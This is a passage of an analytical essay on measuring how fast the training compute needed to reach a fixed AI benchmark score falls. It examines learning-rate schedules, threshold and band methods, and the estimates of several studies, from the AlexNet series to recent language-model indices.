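The crossing point matters most for Transformer (base), where reaching the target 20% of the way through training accounts for a factor of 5 in the 61-fold gain. The 20% is a round number, but it doesn't have to be exact. A crossing at 15% would give an 81-fold gain and a halving time of 5.7 months, while one at 25% would give a 48-fold gain and a halving time of 6.4 months.

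All three comparisons count the older system's whole run, because its final score is the target. If Seq2Seq came very close to that score well before its training ended, the 61-fold figure is too high. AlexNet's learning curve shows that this can happen, but checking it for Seq2Seq would require that model's own curve.

### AlexNet's last 28 epochs

AlexNet's learning rate fell tenfold every 30 epochs, as in the original paper. Two epochs after the second cut, at epoch 62, the network had reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy. The remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. If AlexNet's developers had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated the 30-fold gain mentioned earlier, since $44 \times 62/90 \approx 30.3$. The halving time would have been

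$$h = \frac{83.9 \times \ln 2}{\ln 30.3} \approx 17.0\text{ months}$$

instead of 15.4. The gain shrinks by a third but the halving time lengthens by only a tenth. The 30-fold figure may also be slightly too low, since it still charges EfficientNet-b0 for 4 epochs and a target of 78.8% is a little easier.

Hernandez and Brown mentioned this weakness but thought correcting for it would make the measurement too complicated to explain. One possible correction is to set the target slightly below the baseline's final score, where its learning curve is still rising, and to count each model's training compute only until it reaches that target.

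### Crossings at epoch 31

With the standard stepped schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the learning rate fell tenfold. Large updates had been keeping their accuracy down, and it jumped once the updates became smaller. The epoch at which a network reached the target therefore depended more on when the learning rate was cut than on how good the network was.

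This is why Hernandez and Brown's smoother schedule often cut the measured compute by a factor of 2 to 4, though it didn't meaningfully change final accuracy. The published results fit that range. On the smooth schedule, ResNet-50 reached the target at epoch 8 and ResNet-18 at epoch 15, which are 3.9 and 2.1 times earlier than epoch 31.

If every retrained network after AlexNet had reached the target at epoch 31, GoogLeNet's gain would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold, barely enough to set a record. ShuffleNet v2's gain would have been 16-fold instead of 25-fold, and the halving time up to 2018 would have been 18 months instead of 16. A detail of the training schedule can determine which models set records but have only a modest effect on the long-run rate.

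### Why a checkpoint understates a model

Smoothing the schedule reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A high learning rate moves a model's parameters quickly towards better values but also makes them bounce around. Lowering the rate lets them settle. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares this to moving along a river at the bottom of a valley. While the rate is high, the model travels downstream but bounces between the valley's sides, and its loss reflects its height above the river. When the rate falls, the model descends to the river, and its loss then reflects how far downstream it has travelled.

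Most language-model developers have used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve, typically to 10% of its peak at the planned end of training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compares cosine schedules of different lengths. At each length tested, the run planned to end there had the best perplexity. A checkpoint from a longer run was worse at the same compute because its learning rate was still too high.

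*ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, also warns that a score at 0.4 billion tokens in one of its 3.2-billion-token runs is not what a run planned to end there would achieve.

Learning curves can be even more misleading when developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, as some now do. The developers of *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a small language model, held the rate at its peak from about step 20,000 to step 68,461, and the loss hardly moved. One observer mistook this plateau for a stall, but nearly all of the remaining improvement came after it. If the target were a loss just below the plateau, the run would reach it only after step 68,461, even if lowering the rate earlier would have reached it sooner.

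This type of schedule also offers a remedy, because a researcher can copy the model at any point in the constant phase and lower the rate on the copy alone. The copy is then a finished model from a shorter run. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with a Japanese language model. In the 2024 comparison of schedules, lowering the rate over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine runs almost exactly. The total compute should include those last steps, so a copy taken at step 80,000 and finished over 20,000 more steps has used 100,000 steps of training.

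Averaging the parameters over a stretch of training takes even less compute, because it needs no extra training. In the same comparison, averaged checkpoints from a long cosine run performed about as well as shorter runs planned to end at those points. Averaging also helped in runs with a constant learning rate, though not quite as much as lowering the rate.

Portes, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates*, trained image classifiers while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate within one run, in cycles that doubled in length. They used the accuracy at the end of each cycle to estimate the accuracy of a separate run as long as all the training up to that point. On ResNet-50, the accuracies from one 512-epoch run differed by less than 0.1 points on average from those of six separate runs totalling 1,008 epochs.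 With some other training methods, the cyclic run's accuracy was about 0.4 points lower than that of separate runs.

If nobody can repeat the training, a formula might predict what a shorter run would have achieved. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses runs with a constant learning rate to predict loss curves under several other learning-rate schedules, with one adjustable parameter for all model sizes and training lengths. Such formulas need detailed loss curves, which developers often don't publish, and they predict loss instead of benchmark accuracy.

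It is less clear how much the schedule matters when comparing methods. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) ranks warm-up lengths before and after the learning rate falls. The best length before the fall was still the best afterwards in 22 of 30 cases. But in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a study of small language models, a schedule that lowered the learning rate early was ahead in the first part of training, and a slower one gradually caught up. An easy target, reached early in training, would therefore favour the early-decaying schedule regardless of which finished better.

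In the AlexNet series, this effect makes progress look slower than it was. AlexNet reached the target at the end of its schedule, when its learning rate was lowest, while the newer networks reached it early in theirs. The newer networks would probably have needed fewer epochs if their runs had been planned to stop at AlexNet's accuracy. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from AlexNet's last 28 epochs, but nobody has measured whether the two are similar in size.

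### Models trained longer than necessary

A published run can also be longer than its final score requires. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduces the AlgoPerf contest, tests this on ResNet-50. With all other settings the same, runs of 186,666 steps ended with a median error of 22.7%, and runs of 233,333 steps ended with 22.6%. The difference is hard to detect among repeated runs, yet the longer schedule used 25% more compute. Researchers who want the best possible score tend to choose long schedules, so comparing their results with runs tuned for speed exaggerates progress.

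Developers of language models often have a good reason to train for longer, since small models take less compute to run and extra training can make up for their size. In a hypothetical case, a model with 2 billion parameters reaches the target after 40 billion tokens, while one with 1 billion parameters needs 120 billion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
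|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 1 billion | 120 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |

The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train, but it uses less to run, which makes up the difference once users have put 120 billion tokens through it. That tradeoff makes sense for a popular model, but in a series of training compute requirements it looks like a decline in efficiency.

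Finding the first crossing doesn't solve this. If the target is the small model's final score, there is no earlier crossing, and if the target is lower, the model is still smaller than the one that would reach it with the least compute. The best remedy is to find a model of a more suitable size made with the same methods. Even within Rotaru's model family, the ratio of training tokens to parameters ranges from about 820 in the smallest model to 22 in the largest.

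These models don't distort the measurement as long as someone also publishes a model that reaches the target with less compute. But if developers increasingly favour small models with long training runs, the measured compute requirement will fall more slowly than the methods improve.

### Noise near the threshold

Two runs of the same program can reach the target at different times, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Coleman, Kang and colleagues reran leading DawnBench entries in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). One entry reached the target accuracy in four runs out of five, and another in three out of five. They also examined entries to MLPerf, an industry contest that times training to a fixed score, and found that a large Transformer entry took 7.2 epochs on average, with a standard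 deviation of 2.1.

An error of that size, about 29%, would change the halving time by less than a tenth over a long series in which compute fell 44-fold. But if compute really halved in one year, the same error in the newer model's crossing could make the halving time appear to be anywhere from 8 to 19 months.

Noise also biases the estimated crossing toward an earlier point in training, because the crossing is defined as the first test on which the model reaches the target. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.3 points below the target and each test has random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The model has a 16% chance of reaching the target on any one test and a 58% chance of reaching it at least once in five independent tests. Testing more often therefore makes a model look more efficient.

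The MLPerf contest requires five runs for image tasks and ten for others, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*). It also sets targets near the best achievable score, partly because accuracy varies much more early in training. In the paper's five runs of ResNet-50, accuracy varied most in the first 30 epochs. Most of the newer networks in the AlexNet series reached the target within their first 30 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown don't report repeated runs.

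Noise in the baseline can matter just as much when its learning curve is nearly flat. An AlexNet training run that happened to score 0.3 points higher at epoch 62 would have reached 79.1% there, 28 epochs early. To avoid basing the target on an unusually high baseline score, AlgoPerf repeats its best run 20 times and uses the median result.

### Bands instead of a threshold

For large language models, researchers usually have only the final score and total compute. Ho and colleagues therefore compare finished models whose scores fall within a 0.3-unit band of their capability scale. They start with the earliest model in the band with a known compute figure, then look for later ones that used less compute than any before them. If at least three models qualify, they fit a line to estimate the yearly fall in compute.

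A band avoids estimating a crossing and excludes models that far overshoot the target. Small errors in a score also matter less, unless the model is near the edge of the band. The cost is that models in the same band are not equally capable. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with a slope $k$ that they estimate within families of models built in the same way. Two models from one family whose capabilities differ by $\Delta$ then differ in compute by a factor of

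$$e^{\Delta/k}$$

Their estimates of $k$ range from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, so a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to between 4.5 and 12 times as much compute. If the first model is at the top of the band and the last is at the bottom, the compute needed could appear to fall by that factor without any improvement in methods. Choosing record-setting models makes this more likely, since models trained with less compute tend to be less capable.

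A band can also exclude a real record. A model that scores above the band with less compute than any model inside it has met the target, so it would count under the definition of the compute requirement.

Narrower bands would reduce the first problem but leave fewer models to compare. Another option is to adjust every model to the same capability before comparing them. With $k = 0.15$, a model that finished 0.1 units above the target would have needed about half its compute to reach the target. The lowest and highest estimates of $k$ give 43% and 61%.

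## Applying the method to language models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain 15 image classifiers because the networks were small. Repeating the main training run of Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's 2024 language model, would take about 29 million times as much compute as retraining AlexNet. Researchers measuring the compute requirement for language models therefore have to rely on what developers have published.

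The method can only use models with a known release date, known training compute and a score on a test that other models have taken. Too few models have all three, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives this as the biggest reason for the wide error bars.

Comparable scores are scarce because language benchmarks saturate quickly, and a test that separates this year's best models is often too hard for models from two years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was a much better model. Conversely, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Few papers report a score that matches an earlier model's on the same test, and many of those that do come from companies that keep their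 training compute secret.

### Perplexity from 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) avoided the saturation problem by using perplexity, which researchers had reported on the same few texts for years. The texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. They gathered about 400 models from more than 200 papers but could use only 231, mainly because papers left out details such as the number of parameters. For the main analysis, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

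Very few of these models had matching perplexities, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one equation to all of them:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

The first term of the loss shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. Better methods have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters and the amount of text by factors that grow exponentially with the number of years $t$ since a reference date. The equation has no term for irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

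The published parameters give $g_N \approx 0.06$ and $g_D \approx 0.90$ per year. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the two rates add, and the halving time is

$$h = \frac{12 \ln 2}{0.06 + 0.90} \approx 8.7\text{ months}.$$

The headline estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. This is the median over many fits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten versions that were best at predicting models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

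The data can't show how much of the progress came from better use of training text and how much from better use of parameters. Fits that raise one rate tend to lower the other, so only their sum is stable, and neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The two estimates imply that nearly all the progress came from better use of text, but Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of it to parameters instead.

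Changes in how papers measured perplexity could also look like progress. Adding a term for the tokenizer's vocabulary size hardly changed the estimated halving time, which was 8.0 months. Context length could matter more, since a model predicts a word better when it has more of the preceding text. By a rough calculation in the paper, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of the reduction from longer contexts is arguably real progress, because new algorithms helped make long contexts practical.

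The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could bias such estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The halving time would then be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data, widening it from the equivalent of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold per year to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The central estimate is still about 3-fold.

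### A direct comparison at three levels

In an appendix, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues directly compared the training compute of models with similar perplexity. They chose three reference levels, named after Nvidia's Megatron-LM, OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepMind's Gopher, and fitted a line to the compute of the models at each level.

| Reference level | Loss | Perplexity | Halving time (months) | Fall per year |
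|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 17.6–21.3 | 14.9 | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 16.3–18.7 | 5.9 | 4.1-fold |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.5–10.2 | 6.9 | 3.3-fold |

The ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave this sensitivity as one reason for not relying on the direct method. The other was that few later models had both a similar perplexity and a known training compute. Still, two of the three halving times fall inside the equation's interval and the third is just outside it, so the equation is not producing a result that the raw data contradict. (The appendix describes the falls as 5-fold to 100-fold "per year", which can't be right, since even a 5-fold fall per year means a halving time of 5 months. The numbers make more sense as total falls between 2019 and 2023.)

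The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant. Perplexity also only weakly predicts how well a model answers exam questions or writes programs. Later studies therefore use benchmarks, so they need a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

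Ho, Denain and colleagues built the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model a single capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predict every score with

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the model's capability, not its compute, and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, not an amount of data. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores near 0% when its capability is far below the difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and near 100% when its capability is far above. The slope $\alpha$ determines how quickly scores rise between these extremes.

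Only differences on this scale have meaning, so Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The table applies the formula to the estimated capabilities of two OpenAI models. The table's second benchmark is made up.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 23% |
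| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 88% |

The two models are 10 points apart on WinoGrande and 64 points apart on the harder benchmark, but both gaps correspond to the same capability difference of 1.05.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That can be enough if different models' sets of benchmarks overlap. For example, if older models took benchmarks 1 and 2 and newer models took benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 connects the two groups. To ensure enough overlap, Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

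The best models gained about 0.55 units per year. A single number can't describe a model fully. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their capability predicts and worse on one that uses pictures. The public index uses the same approach with larger numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with a score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to get better-justified error bars, according to its *Our latest work*.

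In late 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), from a company that tests AI models, was the unweighted average of ten benchmark scores. An average is easier to understand than a fitted capability, but it treats a point on a nearly saturated exam as equal to a point on a new and difficult one. The index also included tasks that require a model to use software tools. Hardly any developer was training models for such tasks in 2023, which is part of the reason older models score low on the index.

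### Bands of the capability scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues used their scale to estimate the compute requirement directly, with the 0.3-unit bands described earlier. The best models improve by about the width of one band in half a year.

| Band | Models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 12 | 5-fold |
| 0.9–1.2 | 11 | 3-fold |
| 1.2–1.5 | 9 | 400-fold |
| 1.3–1.6 | 7 | 300-fold |
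| 1.4–1.7 | 12 | 10-fold |
| 1.7–2.0 | 10 | 40-fold |
| 1.8–2.1 | 8 | 20-fold |
| 1.9–2.2 | 9 | 10-fold |
| 2.0–2.3 | 8 | 2-fold |
| 2.1–2.4 | 6 | 2-fold |

The median is 10-fold per year, a halving time of 3.6 months. The ten estimates provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because neighbouring bands share two thirds of their range and probably many of their models. The 400-fold and 300-fold estimates, for instance, are nearly the same measurement. At most four of the ten bands can be chosen without any overlap. One such choice gives 5, 400, 40 and 2, and another gives 5, 10, 40 and 2. The median, taken as the geometric mean of the two middle values, is 14-fold for the first choice and 7-fold for the second. A median of 10 is therefore a fair summary, but four estimates this widely spread can't determine it precisely.

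Ho, Denain and colleagues put more trust in a statistical estimate, in which capability equals $k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$. The slope $k$ comes from three families of Llama models, and $b$ stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. Among the most capable models of each date, $b$ rose by 0.297 per year, and the average $k$ was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

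$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

per year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* uses this six-fold figure in its plain-language summary.

The most capable models are often not the most efficient ones. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest $b$ at each date, which is closer to what the compute requirement measures, the rate rose to 9-fold per year. The rate depends even more on the value of $k$. Estimating $k$ separately from each of the three Llama families gives 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. Estimating it from all models at once gives 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which models they follow, though this probably understates progress because it attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives 20-fold. The statistical approach is therefore still uncertain, as the bands are, but its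 uncertainty comes mostly from $k$, which is estimated from just 12 models.

### Thresholds on the Intelligence Index

Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, stayed closer to Hernandez and Brown's method. Scher set thresholds on the AAII at 5-point intervals from 5 to 65 and, for each threshold, listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models' training compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections, and the main analysis used only those that Epoch AI grades as Confident or Likely.

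| Threshold | Models that reached it | Record-setting models | First to last record | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
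| 35 | 30 | 5 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 6-fold |

Two models had reached a score of 65, but only one of them set a record, so there is no slope for that threshold. The median slope for the other twelve thresholds is 1.21 orders of magnitude per year, which means the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, or halves every 3 months.

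Scher also calculated a weighted mean, using subjective weights of between 5 and 9 for the thresholds up to 45 and zero for the higher ones, whose records span less than two months. The result was 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. This is a halving time of 2 months. The threshold of 45 contributes almost a third of the total, and the weighted mean of the other eight is 25-fold per year. The median is the safer summary because one implausible slope hardly changes it.

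Changing the sample affected these summaries less than one might expect. With every available compute estimate, including the Speculative ones, the weighted mean was 55-fold and the median was 70-fold. With only the Confident estimates, the weighted mean was 47-fold and the median was 13-fold. Scher's overall judgement, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

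As a check, Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Alibaba model that scored higher with one-eleventh of the compute. The newer model came out about seven and a half months later, which makes the fall equivalent to 46-fold per year. The comparison shows that compute requirements can fall this fast, at least over a few months. However, Scher chose the pair partly because both models were among the most efficient of their time, and the newer one generates far more text per answer, so the comparison isn't evidence of the typical rate.

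### A single exam, with and without small developers

Mertens and colleagues used one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Their sample of 809 models, dating from October 2022 to March 2025, excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They corrected every score for guessing, so that 0% is the score expected from chance and 100% is a perfect score. Their target was 15% on this corrected scale, which equals about 23.5% of questions right when there are ten options. They chose a low target because a model had reached it by January 2023, which gave them the longest series.

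Among ten major developers, the first model to reach the target was Google's Flan-UL2, with a score of 16.6% and $10^{23.1}$ FLOP. The one that reached it with the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 18.0% and $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. The ratio is $10^{1.7}$, or 50-fold. (Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down and retraining a larger model, whose own training the count leaves out.)

Mertens and colleagues don't convert the 50-fold fall into a yearly rate. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of their data, it averages about 6-fold per year, a halving time of 4.6 months. Measuring only up to the last record would give a faster rate. If that record came after 18 months, for example, the fall would be 14-fold per year.

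Part of the 50-fold fall comes from a change of developer. Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression that separates the effects of compute, release period and developer on a model's score. By their estimate, a typical model from the last period needed 7.5 times less compute than one from the first to reach the same score, and Nvidia's models needed about 10 times less than Google's from the same period. The two factors multiply to about 75, which is more than 50 because Minitron also scored slightly higher. The compute requirement includes both factors because it is the minimum over all models. A developer whose efficiency relative to others stayed constant would have seen only the 7.5-fold gain.

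When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or about 63-fold per year over the same 26 months. They mention this result in passing and don't name the models behind it. If the series still began with Flan-UL2, the record-setting model used only about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which is hard to believe. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models needed about 35 times that much compute to rise above chance on the easier MMLU, even after training on 64,000 similar questions. A wrong compute figure or leaked test questions seem at least as likely an explanation as an 8,000-fold improvement in methods. Many of the modified models inherit their token count from a base model, and a single mistake in that count would be enough to create a false record.

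### Why the estimates differ

| Target and method | Period | Fall in compute per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, fitted equation | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 |
| Capability, fitted equation | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 4.7 |
| Capability bands, median | Mostly 2023–2025 | 10-fold | 3.6 |
| AAII thresholds, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.0 |
| AAII thresholds, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 2.1 |
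| 15% on MMLU-Pro, major developers | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 |
| 15% on MMLU-Pro, all developers | 2023–2025 | 63-fold | 2.0 |

Much of the gap between the perplexity study and the rest probably comes from what the targets measure. Training a model to follow instructions or answer exam questions can raise benchmark scores a great deal with little compute, but perplexity hardly reflects it. The studies also cover different periods, so part of the gap may come from progress speeding up. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their data by comparing the rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, but the difference was large only for the split at 2017, and they didn't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

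The choice of sample can affect the result even more than the choice of target. For the same exam and score, widening the sample from ten major developers to all developers changed the measured fall in required compute from 50-fold to 8,000-fold. Adding models to a sample can only lower the compute requirement at each date. The fall looks faster if the added low-compute models were released late in the period, and slower if they were released early. Small developers have released many more low-compute models in recent years than they had by early 2023, so a wider sample will usually show a faster fall.

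Missing early models have a similar effect. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the AAII and is the first model in Scher's data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5, with a score of 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. The series for the lowest thresholds therefore start with the compute of a model that scored far above them. At 20, which is close to GPT-4's score, the compute needed fell 9-fold per year, more slowly than at 5, 10 or 15. A band would exclude GPT-4 from comparisons at the lowest scores, which is one reason bands might give lower rates than thresholds.

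Short series can also produce extreme annual rates. The records at the AAII threshold of 45 span less than seven months. Compute fell about 330-fold along the fitted line in that time, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a full year.

The studies also differ in which models they include. Scher includes reasoning models at their highest setting, so part of the measured saving reflects extra computation when the model answers. Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models. In their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models trained on the outputs of larger models, while Scher includes them.

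These estimates can differ without any of them being wrong, because the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro and the compute needed to score 45 on the AAII are different quantities. In most cases, the benchmark studies found that the required compute fell by more than 3-fold per year. I would put more weight on the estimates from 6-fold to 16-fold than on those near 60-fold, because the higher estimates depend on one extreme slope or on unnamed models.

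### Estimates in use in 2026

Several papers from the second half of 2026 build on older measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still uses the halving time of 8.4 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold per year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives 2-fold to 6-fold, which is close to the original interval from the perplexity study and excludes most of the benchmark results. These figures differ mostly because the papers chose differently among the same few studies.

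Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives a much lower estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6-fold per year, or a halving time of 18 months. The estimate holds training data and model size fixed, so it excludes gains from better data and any gains that appear only as models grow, both of which can lower a compute requirement.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured the score that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the compute needed to reach a given score. They used about 5,000 existing model checkpoints and 2,000 that they tested themselves, from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve near the top of the range of scores at every level of compute, then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models still held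 for later ones. On four of the six, the share of later models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share, but on mathematics the curve kept moving up.

A stable curve and a compute requirement that falls 10-fold per year can coexist to some extent, even though better methods should raise the scores available at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues' curve describes the upper part of a large population of models, while the compute requirement depends only on the single model that reaches the score with the least compute. Among 1,000 later models, 20 could rise above the old curve without changing the share below it by more than 2 percentage points, and those 20 could include every new record for least compute.

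## Fitting a halving time to a few record-setting models

The compute requirement depends on a single model at each date, so estimates of how fast it falls use very few data points. Scher's fits for the Artificial Analysis index used two to eight models per threshold, and Ho and colleagues fitted a line to a capability band if at least three models qualified.

The procedure is simple:

1. Sort the models that reached the target by release date.
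2. Go through them in order and keep each one that used less training compute than every earlier one.
3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models kept, and fit a straight line.
4. Convert the slope of the line into a halving time.

The usual way to fit the line is ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If $t_i$ is the release date of model $i$ in years, $y_i$ is the base-2 logarithm of its compute, and $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then the slope and the halving time in months are

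$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}, \qquad h = -\frac{12}{b}$$

### The six ImageNet records

The table uses the dates and compute figures that OpenAI published for the AlexNet series.

| Model | Years after AlexNet | log₂ of compute (teraFLOP/s-days) | Compute relative to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 1.63 | 9% above |
| GoogLeNet | 2.29 | −0.49 | 15% below |
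| MobileNet v1 | 4.88 | −1.84 | 31% above |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 5.09 | −2.74 | 21% below |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 6.08 | −3.06 | 6% above |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.99 | −3.86 | 1% below |

The slope is −0.765, so the compute needed halved 0.765 times per year, which gives a halving time of 15.7 months. That is close to the 15.4 months from the end points and the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown published.

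The textbook interval for the slope comes from the scatter around the line, which here has a standard deviation of 0.30 halvings, or about 23% in compute. Six points minus the two fitted quantities (slope and height) leave four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. The result is 0.765 ± 0.143 halvings per year, or a halving time of 13.2 to 19.3 months. With three points, there is only one degree of freedom, and the multiplier rises to 12.7. A line through two points fits perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate an interval.

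### Why the textbook interval misleads

The interval assumes that the points scatter independently around the line and that nobody chose them for their low compute. Record-setting models break both assumptions. Each record has to be lower than the last, so the slope is always negative, even if compute has no real trend. Testing whether the slope differs from zero is therefore almost meaningless.

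The first model enters the series because it came first, while every later model enters because it used little compute. The first model also strongly affects the fitted line because its date is usually far from the average. AlexNet, one of six networks, accounts for 53% of $\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2$.

If Hernandez and Brown had kept the same target but had no compute figure for AlexNet, their series would have started with VGG-11, which appeared two weeks before GoogLeNet and needed six times as much compute to reach the target. The fitted halving time would have been 11.8 months, below the interval of 13.2 to 19.3 months. Removing any one of the other five records, and adding any network that then becomes a record, gives a halving time between 14.3 and 16.4 months.

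This problem is mostly hypothetical for ImageNet, because the target is AlexNet's own score, but it occurs with language models, as the missing compute estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

Release dates also cluster. MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1 came out eleven weeks apart, and models released close together tend to share techniques, so six records provide less information than six independent measurements would. The dates can also be debatable. OpenAI dates AlexNet to June 2012, but the network won its contest at the end of September, and using the later date shortens the halving time to 15.1 months.

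### Apparent progress without any real progress

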